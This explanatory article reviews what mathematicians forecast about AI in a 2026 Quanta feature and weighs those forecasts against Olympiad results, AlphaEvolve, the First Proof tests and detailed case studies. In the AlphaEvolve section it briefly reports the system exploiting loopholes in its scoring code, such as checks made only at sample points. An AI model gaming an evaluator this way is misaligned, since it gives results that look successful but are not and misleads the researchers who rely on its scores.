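# What mathematicians expected of AI in Quanta Magazine's April 2026 feature, and how the forecasts fared

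## What did Quanta report, and who called it only the beginning?

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a feature by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, appeared in Quanta Magazine on 13 April 2026. Mathematicians told Kakaes how they were using AI and what they expected from it. Some foresaw important discoveries within a year or so, while others thought the hardest problems would stay out of its reach, and even enthusiasts worried about how students would learn. Evidence on these expectations came by September 2026, when Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, the weekly dispatch he now writes for Quanta, that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. This question about the equations of fluid flow was one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open.

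### Problems, proofs and models

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe, or at least propose, but have not proved. A proof derives the statement from accepted assumptions and covers every case, so even a large number of confirming examples is not a proof. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this with a single counterexample, which they found by computer: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

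An open problem is a question to which nobody knows the answer, unlike a competition problem, whose setters already have a solution. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, gives contestants nine hours for six problems, and they can be sure that each has a solution a gifted teenager could find in that time. Nobody has that assurance about an open problem. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote in July 2025 that good research takes months or years, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his website. Litt suspected that AI would struggle with such research for the same reasons it struggled with many jobs, such as trouble with long-term planning and consistency and a lack of training data, though he allowed that some of these obstacles might soon be overcome.

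*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes AI as "a broad spectrum of computer tools designed to perform increasingly complex cognitive tasks". Most of the tools in the April feature rely on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text, including proofs and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models can write a false step as fluently as a true one, so somebody has to check what they produce. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself. It might write a program, run it, read the result and then try something else, sometimes alongside other agents.

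### The turning point of 2025

Kakaes put the tipping point in the summer of 2025. That July several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which few mathematicians had expected so soon. The result made people curious, although it did not show that AI could do research. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began to try them on their own questions and, according to Kakaes, were surprised to find that the models could help with new mathematics too. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), probably the best-known mathematician using these tools, told him that 2025 was the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

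Much of the article covers three research projects: a proof in optimization theory that Ernest Ryu found with ChatGPT, an unexpected structure that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found in the mathematics of shuffling, and a proof in algebraic geometry that Ravi Vakil and others worked out with Gemini. Kakaes wrote that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough", and that some were on a par with work in professional journals.

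The headline makes a bolder claim than Litt or Kakaes did. In *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, a 2026 Science Friday radio segment, Litt said that the claim that AI was revolutionizing mathematics "definitely has not come true yet". He did see "leading indicators", and he said that AI was already changing how he and other professionals worked. Kakaes, looking back in September on his months of reporting, similarly wrote that fundamental change "had not yet arrived" but that he could not avoid concluding that it was coming.

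### Whose words were "just the beginning"?

The phrase "just the beginning" comes from Quanta Magazine, and no mathematician in the article says either that or "only the beginning". It appears on the magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* page, which lists recent articles. The second sentence of the two-sentence summary under the article's headline reads, "Mathematicians think this is just the beginning." The summary contains no names or quotations.

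The closest remark in the article is from Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who worked with Tao on AlphaEvolve. He said that AI was becoming "useful and usable", and added, "This is the beginning of the new way we will do mathematics." His claim is narrower than the magazine's because he was talking about how mathematicians work. The magazine's sentence follows one about the rapid pace of new results, so it reads as a forecast of many more.

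The sentence is still a fair paraphrase of part of what Kakaes heard. Ryu expected the models to keep improving, Litt saw no sign of a slowdown, and Kakaes wrote that few people saw signs of stagnation. But the sentence leaves out the disagreement about how far the improvement would go, and the word "mathematicians" doesn't identify them or show how many held this view.

### The people Kakaes quoted

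Kakaes quoted fourteen mathematicians by name. The last column of the table lists their ties to AI companies, as reported in the feature; the starting date of Ken Ono's job is from his CV.

| Mathematician | Main fields | Employer in April 2026 | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao | Analysis, number theory, combinatorics | UCLA | Research with Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, from January 2025 |
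| Javier Gómez-Serrano | Partial differential equations | Brown University | Research with Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, from January 2025 |
| Geordie Williamson | Representation theory | University of Sydney | Research with a DeepMind mathematician, using AlphaEvolve |
| Jordan Ellenberg | Number theory, algebraic geometry | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Same project as Williamson |
| Nicolás Libedinsky | Representation theory | University of Chile | Same project as Williamson |
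| Ravi Vakil | Algebraic geometry | Stanford University | Research with two people then at DeepMind, using Gemini |
| Ernest Ryu | Optimization | OpenAI, on leave from UCLA | Employee |
| Ken Ono | Number theory, combinatorics | Axiom Math, on leave from the University of Virginia | "Founding mathematician" since December 2025 |
| Daniel Litt | Algebraic geometry, number theory | University of Toronto | None mentioned |
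| Akshay Venkatesh | Number theory | Institute for Advanced Study | None mentioned |
| Igor Pak | Combinatorics | UCLA | None mentioned |
| Johannes Schmitt | Algebraic geometry | ETH Zurich | None mentioned |
| Jeremy Avigad | Logic, computer-aided reasoning | Carnegie Mellon University | None mentioned |
| Joel David Hamkins | Logic, set theory | University of Notre Dame | None mentioned |

Kakaes also cited DeepMind's vice president of science Pushmeet Kohli, mentioned the early work of François Charton, who is now at Axiom, and quoted one mathematician anonymously.

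Eight of the fourteen either worked for an AI company, as Ono and Ryu did, or had done research with one. Ono told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that he had asked himself whether science would gain more from another 20 papers "that only people in my field will read" or from his joining the AI movement. He then moved to Silicon Valley to join Axiom, a startup that develops AI tools for verifying proofs. *Point convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) gives UCLA as Jang and Ryu's address and dates the first announcement of their proof to October 2025. Ryu joined OpenAI some months later, and the feature does not make clear whether he made his forecasts before or after that.

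Mathematicians who collaborate with a company have weaker ties to it than its employees do, and the collaboration gives them an advantage as forecasters. AlphaEvolve and one of the two systems that Vakil's group used were not open to the public, so these mathematicians had seen systems that most of their colleagues had not. They had also seen them at their best, with the company's own specialists helping.

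However, people's views did not closely follow these ties. Tao had worked with DeepMind for over a year and still thought the models of the time were nowhere near solving the greatest problems. The feature mentions no ties for Litt, who made its boldest long-range forecast. Ono was "deeply concerned" about training and the future of work.

### How far fourteen people can speak for mathematicians

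A reporter who wants to know what AI can do will look for people who have done something with it. That is a sensible way to find out what experts could do with AI, but it gives very little evidence of how common such use was or how widely other mathematicians shared the expectations.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, the site where mathematicians share papers before journal review. In March, 4.75 percent of papers disclosed any use of AI, and in 1.39 percent (73 out of 5,265) AI contributed to the mathematics, not just to the wording or the code. By August that second figure had reached 14.09 percent. The real shares must be higher, since some authors use AI without saying so, and a language model did the counting, with volunteers still checking its answers. Even so, someone like Gómez-Serrano,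 who estimated that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI, was far from typical in April. Frequent use also did not always bring a large gain. In *LLMs in math 2026*, Pixton (2026) reports using language models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15 percent, because the main bottleneck is still his own understanding.

The choice of fields also matters. Six of the fourteen work at least partly in combinatorics or number theory. Jin and colleagues found that AI had contributed to the mathematics in 11.74 percent of combinatorics papers and 7.95 percent of number theory papers over the whole period. In numerical analysis, which has more papers than number theory, the figure was 1.91 percent, and nobody in the feature works in that field.

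The evidence on opinions is thinner. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and October. They did so because, in their view, the leading voices had been famous mathematicians speculating "from the safety of a secure job". The complaint fits the April feature, in which Kakaes quoted no graduate student by name and nearly all the worries about students came from established researchers. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and they warn readers against blanket statements about what mathematicians believe.

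Later attempts have similar limits. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, asks respondents about their professional and economic position so that readers can see how material interests shape opinions, and says that the questionnaire is not a rigorous survey. An anonymous online vote in November was open only to people with a journal article from the past five years. theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on Mastodon, thought this filter reasonable but pointed out that it excludes new PhDs whose first paper is still under review. Participants in each case chose whether to take part, so none of these exercises can show what share of all mathematicians agreed with Tao or with Pak.

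The feature also includes no outright opponents of AI. Venkatesh and Hamkins voiced serious worries in April, but neither called for resisting AI. "Knowledge Collapse", a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, criticizes serious journals for "repeating industry talking points" about machines overtaking mathematicians. In September Kakaes wrote that some mathematicians had called for resistance to AI, or even for "total opposition" to its use in the field.

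Kakaes wrote that nobody he spoke with thought AI would replace mathematicians. But he also described many nervous jokes about becoming obsolete at the big annual mathematics conference in Washington in January 2026, where everyone insisted on the record that AI would be a helpmate. If that was the general mood, the quotations in the feature probably understate mathematicians' anxiety.

### When they said it, and what Kakaes had expected

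The feature gives almost no dates for its interviews. According to his later account, Kakaes reported it from the autumn of 2025 into the first months of 2026, so some quotations may have been nearly half a year old when the article came out. Because AI changes quickly, this affects any remark about "current" models. It also affects Ryu's forecast for the year ahead, which could start as early as the end of October 2025, when he finished announcing his proof, or as late as the spring of 2026.

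In the same September dispatch, Kakaes admitted that he had expected the impact of AI on mathematics "to be limited", with some interesting niche uses. He knew that language models made things up, he had found them unreliable in his own limited use, and after two and a half decades in journalism he was used to hype from the technology industry. The reporting changed his mind, and he came to think that his intuition for exponential growth had been off. He wrote this after a summer of striking results, which may have affected how he remembered his earlier doubts, but his account does count against the suspicion that he sought out enthusiasts to confirm what he already believed. In May he discussed the article, and why mathematicians do mathematics at all, on The Quanta Podcast's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He now covers new results and the arguments about them in his dispatch.

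### What the forecasts were about

The forecasts in the feature cover five subjects. Ryu discussed near-term discoveries. Pak and Tao discussed the hardest problems, with Tao considering the models of the day and Pak looking centuries ahead. Litt said how soon he expected AI to produce better mathematics than any human. Tao and Gómez-Serrano expected new ways of working, and Tao hoped, among other things, that computers would check proofs on a large scale. The fifth subject was the profession itself. Ono feared for the training of young mathematicians, Venkatesh for the values of the discipline, and Williamson for the worth of a craft to which people have given their lives.

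## What could AI do in mathematics when the forecasts were made?

The forecasters could draw on three sets of measured results: the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and First Proof, a February 2026 test on unpublished research questions. Each came from a fixed list of problems, so both failures and successes are on record.

### The Olympiad of July 2025

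OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. About a tenth of the students reached that score. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) credits OpenAI's result to a "general-purpose reasoning model". DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached a silver-medal score on problems that people had first translated into Lean.

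Both models failed on problem 6, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be laid on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one bare square. The answer is 2,112, and a full solution needs both an arrangement with that many tiles and a proof that no arrangement uses fewer.

The result was weak evidence of AI's ability to do research, mainly because research takes much longer. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Litt said that good research takes months or years, while contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem. The setters also choose problems that need no advanced theory.

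### AlphaEvolve and its 67 problems

AlphaEvolve is for problems where the aim is to build an object with the best possible score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The user supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs, scores them, and passes some of the better ones to a language model, which alters them. It then scores the altered programs, and the best of those go into the next round.

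One of their examples is to find the largest number of lines that can join 50 points without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A version with five points can be worked by hand. The evaluator could add 1 to the score for each line and subtract 1 for each triangle or four-line loop.

| Rule in the program | Lines | Triangles and four-line loops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
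| The same, and join 5 to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Join every point to every other | 10 | 25 | −15 |

If AlphaEvolve starts with the first program, the language model might produce the other two by altering it. The third draws the most lines but scores worst, so AlphaEvolve would drop it and build on the second, which draws a pentagon. The pentagon's five lines are the maximum.

In the usual "search mode", each program searches for the object rather than drawing it directly, and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best one found so far. A single slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. In the harder "generalizer mode", one program has to work for many sizes. The pentagon rule would do badly there, because joining ten points in a ring gives only ten lines, while the best network on ten points has 15.

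The loop needs a numerical score to increase, preferably one that rises a little when the object gets a little better. It does not produce proofs by itself. A score of 5 shows that five lines are possible, but not that six are impossible. A computer could check all 1,024 networks on five points, but there are 2¹²²⁵ networks on 50 points, so somebody has to find an argument that covers them all.

This problem has a short proof. Suppose every point has *d* neighbours. Each neighbour leads to *d* − 1 further points, and these must all be different, since any overlap would close a triangle or a four-line loop. The network therefore has at least 1 + *d* + *d*(*d* − 1) = 1 + *d*² points. With 50 points, *d* can be at most 7, which allows 50 × 7 ÷ 2 = 175 lines, and mathematicians know a network that has exactly 175. A slightly longer version of the argument covers networks whose points have different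 numbers of neighbours. Scoring more networks would not have produced this reasoning. The Olympiad's tile problem, which Georgiev and colleagues included among their 67, also divides into a construction and a proof.

Other systems can sometimes supply the proof. AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid whose side is a prime number *p*. It found a construction that works for infinitely many primes. Deep Think then proved a formula for the size of the set, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translated that proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. The gain in three dimensions was small because the new construction improved only the terms after ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*², which were already in the earlier bound.

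According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems (34 percent) and matched it on 36 (54 percent), which leaves 8 (12 percent) where it fell short. These figures are not a success rate on open problems, because the list included solved problems, where AlphaEvolve could at best match the known answer, and most of the 67 were of the kind the system was designed for. However, Georgiev and colleagues reported on every problem they tried, even those attempted only briefly.

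People contributed a good deal to AlphaEvolve's results, which were much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. In one experiment, it was searching for small sets of a related type and stalled well short of the best known size. When the team told it only that this size was possible, it improved at once and eventually reached it. The team also had to write the evaluator carefully, because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in it, such as code that checked a condition only at sample points. The main advantage was speed. Gómez-Serrano told Kakaes that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team took a day or two for each, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields.

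Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new insight. It can still find things nobody asked for, such as the hypercubes in the mathematics of shuffling.

### First Proof, February 2026

Eleven mathematicians, among them the Fields medallist Martin Hairer and Lauren Williams of Harvard, set up First Proof to test whether AI could answer research questions without an expert's help. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that came up naturally in their own research, in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. The author of each question had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, or intermediate steps towards a larger theorem, and many would not have merited a paper of their own.

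To keep the answers out of training data, the team chose proofs that had never appeared online or in a talk and posted them only in encrypted form. They tried about 20 candidate questions on public models, with data sharing turned off, and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. The precautions were not perfect, because Hairer had once put a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT found it and cited it as a detailed proof.

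The questions came out on 5 February and the solutions on 13 February, according to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Williams told Scientific American that she and a coauthor had needed more than a week to solve her own problem, so people would probably not manage in that time without AI. OpenAI, however, suggested that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week.

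Experts discussed the answers on a public message board, without formal grading, and opinions changed as they read. OpenAI first thought its model's proof for problem 2 was probably right, then withdrew the claim after reading the official commentary. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Google's entrant, Aletheia, as an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that generates a proof, checks it and corrects it in a loop. Aletheia produced two versions of its answer to problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that one is valid and the other contains a well-hidden fatal error.

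| System | Problems apparently solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, in the organisers' tests | 9, 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 5 |
| Google's Aletheia | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 (experts disagreed about 8) | 6 |
| At least one of these | All except 1 and 3 | 8 |

The published counts differ because they measure different things. Google's six is the best total for a single system. OpenAI solved five problems, three of which Google also solved, so together they solved eight, or seven without the disputed one. Williams estimated "somewhere around six to eight" in Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). The April feature's "over half" is consistent with all of these totals except OpenAI's five.

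The amount of human help also varied. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. Google's team reported "absolutely no human intervention", which outsiders could not confirm at the time. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) found a large gap between the companies' results and everyone else's. Amateurs and professional mathematicians who linked public models to check one another's work solved only one problem beyond the two in the table. The companies may have had stronger unreleased models, better software around them or more human input than they disclosed.

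Some of the correct answers were good. On problem 10, a public model found a faster method than the one submitted by the problem's author, Tamara Kolda, although the main idea was in an earlier paper that the model did not cite. But AI also produced what Litt described to Howlett as "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", in which a crucial mistake could be deep inside a tedious calculation.

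### The later batches

A stricter second batch followed in June 2026, too late for the April feature. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests themselves. Each system got one attempt at ten new problems, with up to 24 hours and no human help, and could use only publicly available models. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

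| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The first two systems and Momus are "harnesses", software that calls a model many times and checks its work. Schmitt at ETH Zurich and Tao at UCLA, who both appeared in the April feature, helped build them. Together, the four systems gave passing answers to seven problems. ProofCouncil passed six and might have passed a seventh, but a technical fault left it with no answer to problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness solved flawlessly.

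These results make the February counts more believable, because under blind grading and with no human help, public models solved about as many problems as the companies' internal systems had appeared to solve four months before. The referees reported that many of the failed answers covered routine steps meticulously but passed over the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, that contains no such theorem.

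How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its authors four to five months of serious effort. Guth had spent a third of his working time on problem 4 for about two weeks, but no system made substantial progress on it. Litt's contrast between hours and months was therefore less reliable than it had seemed after the Olympiad.

By October the best systems had improved again. First Proof (2026) reported that in the third batch ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run by itself, solved seven for a total of $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. The only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, made major errors in every answer. The scores are not strictly comparable across batches because the problems were new each time and the third batch allowed longer proofs, but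 there is no sign that the test had become easier.

### Unreported failures

Most news about AI and mathematics does not list the problems the AI failed to solve. Tao told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Selective reporting can make AI look much more successful than it is. Suppose people try AI on 1,000 open problems and it solves 20, a true success rate of 2 percent. They announce all 20 successes but only 20 of the 980 failures. A reader who counts the reports finds 20 successes in 40 attempts and concludes that AI solves half of such problems. In general, if the true rate is *p* and people report every success but only a fraction *r* of the failures, the apparent rate is *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). This equals *p* if people report every failure and rises to 100 percent if they report none, however low *p* is.

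Unreported failures can also make AI seem to be improving when people are only using it more. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and the success rate stays at 2 percent, announced successes rise from 20 to 100.

The remedy is to choose the problems in advance and report every result. Adamczewski and Bloom did this later in 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with 68 open Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and four other AIs solved none. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that it had posed about 4,000. The success rate was therefore about 9 percent, or about 6 percent counting only full solutions. Solving hundreds of open problems is remarkable at either rate, but readers could not have calculated the rate from the solutions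 alone.

AlphaEvolve's 67 problems and First Proof's ten were therefore better evidence in April than a much longer list of announced successes. Some of the bias remains, because a company whose model had done badly at the Olympiad or on First Proof could have chosen not to report it.

### The trend as it looked in April 2026

The Olympiad, AlphaEvolve and First Proof results measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the claim that AI can do research as a template, with blanks for the tools, the expense, the amount of supervision, the tasks and the success rate. Nearly all of these differed from one test to the next. The order of the results is also misleading, because the AlphaEvolve team did much of its work before the Olympiad but did not publish until November.

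The best evidence of improvement came from First Proof, where the questions stayed the same. Public models solved two of the ten. OpenAI was still training a model when the questions came out, and its researcher James Lee said the model could at first solve the same two, then at least three more as training went on. Repeated attempts and hints from staff may explain part of that gain. Even so, the companies' results were well ahead of what public chatbots could do, so a mathematician who judged AI by those chatbots would have underestimated it.

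Kakaes wrote that if the Olympiad was the moment AI entered an ambitious college mathematics program, First Proof was arguably the moment it finished graduate school. The comparison is fair for proving a lemma that somebody else has stated, but a doctoral student also has to find a question worth asking and often a framework for answering it. Abouzaid and colleagues deliberately left both out of their test. In seven months AI had gone from school competition problems to small pieces of real research, which was good reason to expect many more modest results. There was much less evidence about the greatest open problems, and forecasters who predicted that AI would or would not solve them were relying mostly on their own judgment.

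## How did AI help in Quanta's three main examples?

Experts took part throughout the three projects that Kakaes described at length, whereas First Proof began with finished questions and its organisers tried to keep expert help out. Each of the three teams published its mathematics with an account of how it had used AI, so readers can see fairly precisely what people and machines contributed.

### Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method

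Many practical problems, including the training of neural networks, come down to finding the lowest value of a function. The classic method is gradient descent, which goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847. It finds which way is downhill, takes a step in that direction and repeats. For a function *f* of one variable, the rule is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − *s* × *f*′(*x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the position after *k* steps, *f*′ is the slope and *s* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If *f*(*x*) = *x*²/2, the slope at *x* is *x*, so with *s* = 0.1 each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the minimum at 0.

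In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum. His method first moves a little further in the direction of the previous step, to a look-ahead point *y*ₖ, and then steps downhill from there:

*y*ₖ = *x*ₖ + (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 2) × (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁)

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ − *s* × *f*′(*y*ₖ)

The fraction is 0 for *k* = 1 and rises towards 1, so the method carries over more and more of its previous movement. Starting from 1, the first two steps lead to 0.9 and 0.81, as in gradient descent. The last move was −0.09. Adding a quarter of it, −0.0225, to 0.81 gives a look-ahead point of 0.7875, and the downhill step from there ends at about 0.709. Gradient descent would have reached only 0.729.

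| Steps taken | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 0.282 | −0.019 |
| 15 | 0.206 | −0.058 |

After ten steps, Nesterov's method is more than five times closer to the minimum. It then overshoots 0 and starts to swing back after the fifteenth step. The swings die away on this function, but people understandably worried that they might not on others.

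The open question was whether the points *x*ₖ themselves converge. Quanta Magazine described it as whether the method converges to the optimal value, but Nesterov had already settled that in 1983, when he showed that the gap between *f*(*x*ₖ) and the minimum shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by *k*². The corresponding guarantee for gradient descent is a constant divided by *k*.

The two questions differ only when a function has more than one lowest point, like a valley with a flat floor. For example, *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*²/2 is lowest along the line *x* = 0. Suppose a method visited the points (1/*k*, 1) when *k* is even and (1/*k*, −1) when *k* is odd. The value 1/(2*k*²) would shrink to 0, but the point would keep jumping between two places forever. Nesterov's method does not do this on such a simple function, but nobody could rule out that it would wander forever on some other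 smooth convex (bowl-like) function.

The "42 years" in the April feature run from the publication of the method. The conjecture that the points converge is more recent. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) credits it to H. Attouch and coauthors about ten years ago. By then theorists often studied a continuous version of the method, in which a ball rolls through the landscape with friction that fades as *r*/*t* over time *t*. Nesterov's method corresponds to *r* = 3. Mathematicians had proved that the ball settles at one point when *r* is greater than 3, and also for functions of a single variable, but their technique failed when *r* was exactly 3.

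Ryu wanted a problem that had been open long enough for others to have tried it, but simple enough that a short proof might exist. He had tried this one himself without success. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) describes how he worked on the rolling-ball version from eight until midnight on three consecutive evenings in October 2025. He asked ChatGPT for a proof, looked for the mistake, copied the correct steps into a growing prompt and asked again. When an approach failed, he told the model to try another. According to Jang and Ryu, about 80 percent of its arguments were wrong. Ryu found that the model checked its work better if he pasted the argument into a new chat than if he asked in the same one.

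The step that finally worked is short. For any lowest point *z*, theorists already knew an "energy" that combines the ball's height, its speed and its distance from *z*, and that never increases as the ball rolls. Suppose the ball kept coming back to two different lowest points, *a* and *b*. Subtracting the energy for *b* from the energy for *a* cancels most of the terms. The remaining terms imply that the squared distance to *a* minus the squared distance to *b* must settle on a single number. But if *a* and *b* are 2 units apart, this difference is close to −4 whenever the ball is near *a* and close to 4 whenever it is near *b*. It cannot settle on both, so *a* and *b* must be the same point. Jang and Ryu call the proof quite simple in hindsight, but add that Ryu and several other researchers had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts.

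The published accounts differ slightly on who completed the argument. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), the turning point was a suggestion from the model that was wrong as written. In that account, Ryu saw something useful in its structure and developed it himself, and the model could not assemble a complete proof. In the paper, Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing "the final proof argument". They printed a later conversation with the model rather than the original, so readers cannot tell which account is right. In both, the crucial idea began with ChatGPT, and Ryu had to pick it out from many bad ones.

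Ryu announced the rolling-ball result on 21 October. He then gave ChatGPT that proof and asked it to adapt the ideas to Nesterov's actual method, and he announced the full result on 24 October. On the same day, Boţ and colleagues sent him their own proof, which built on his first post and also covers infinitely many dimensions. Jang and Ryu thought they could have done the adaptation to Nesterov's method without AI in one or two days, so the evidence that AI made a difference comes mainly from the first three evenings. Ryu told OpenAI that the same work might have taken him weeks alone, but that he would have given up after three days. He kept going because ChatGPT steadily supplied new ideas.

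Ryu's checking was essential, but it sometimes missed errors. The first version of the paper also claimed partial results for values of *r* from 1 up to 3. The argument for them came from ChatGPT, and Jang and Ryu checked it less carefully because it was not their main result. They later found an error that invalidated the whole argument, and they withdrew the claim.

The paper still contains a second error. After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt for the rolling-ball problem. It ended by suggesting that the model consider pairs of possible limit points. Jang and Ryu call this a mild hint, although the successful proof begins by doing exactly that. On the third try, the model produced an answer that they accepted as correct and printed in full. But the answer assumes without proof that one integral is finite and deduces that another is finite too. In their introduction,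 Jang and Ryu explain that known techniques cannot establish either fact when *r* = 3, and that both integrals might be infinite. Their own proof avoids these integrals, so the error does not affect the theorem, but it does make the printed answer weaker evidence that the model could have done the work from one prompt.

### Hypercubes among shuffled cards

The second project concerns permutations, which are the possible orderings of a set of items such as numbered cards. Comparing them starts with counting the pairs of cards that are in the wrong order. Of the six orderings of three cards, 123 has no such pairs, 132 and 213 have one each, 231 and 312 have two each, and 321 has three. An arrow goes from one ordering to another whenever swapping two cards turns the first into the second and raises this count. If a path of arrows leads from one ordering to another, the first is smaller in the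 Bruhat order.

The Bruhat interval between two orderings contains both of them and every ordering on the paths between them. From 213, swapping the 1 and the 3 gives 231, and swapping the 2 and the 3 gives 312. One more swap turns either of these into 321. The interval from 213 to 321 therefore has four members, and the arrows between them form a square.

A square is a two-dimensional hypercube. A hypercube of dimension *d* has 2ᵈ corners, one for each way of answering *d* yes-or-no questions, and its edges join corners that differ in a single answer. Not every interval is a hypercube. The one from 123 to 321 contains all six orderings, and six is not a power of 2.

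Hypercubes are common among small intervals but rare among large ones. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for seven cards. Of the intervals whose ends differ by three wrongly ordered pairs, 93 percent are hypercubes. When the ends differ by nine pairs, only 64 of 313,063 are, and beyond nine there are none. Mathematicians could naturally have guessed that large hypercubes do not exist.

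The team's own question was about the *d*-invariant, a number that loosely measures how complex an interval is. For a hypercube, it equals the dimension. They knew how to build intervals on *n* cards with a *d*-invariant of 2*n* − 4 when *n* is even and 2*n* − 5 when *n* is odd, and they wanted to know whether a higher value was possible. There are far too many pairs of orderings to check one by one, but a computer can quickly calculate the *d*-invariant of any given pair. That makes the problem a good fit for AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score best.

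They first tried FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's open-source predecessor, with a cheap language model. For about $10, it found programs that did about as well as the known construction after a small correction by hand. Adam Zsolt Wagner of DeepMind then ran AlphaEvolve for them internally. The instructions were to find a general construction instead of a search, with the known values as a target, and ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" The team used generalizer mode and scored each program on all deck sizes from 10 to 50 cards.

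For several hours the programs improved only slightly on the known values. By the next morning AlphaEvolve had found a program whose *d*-invariants grew faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. The run had tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 at public prices.

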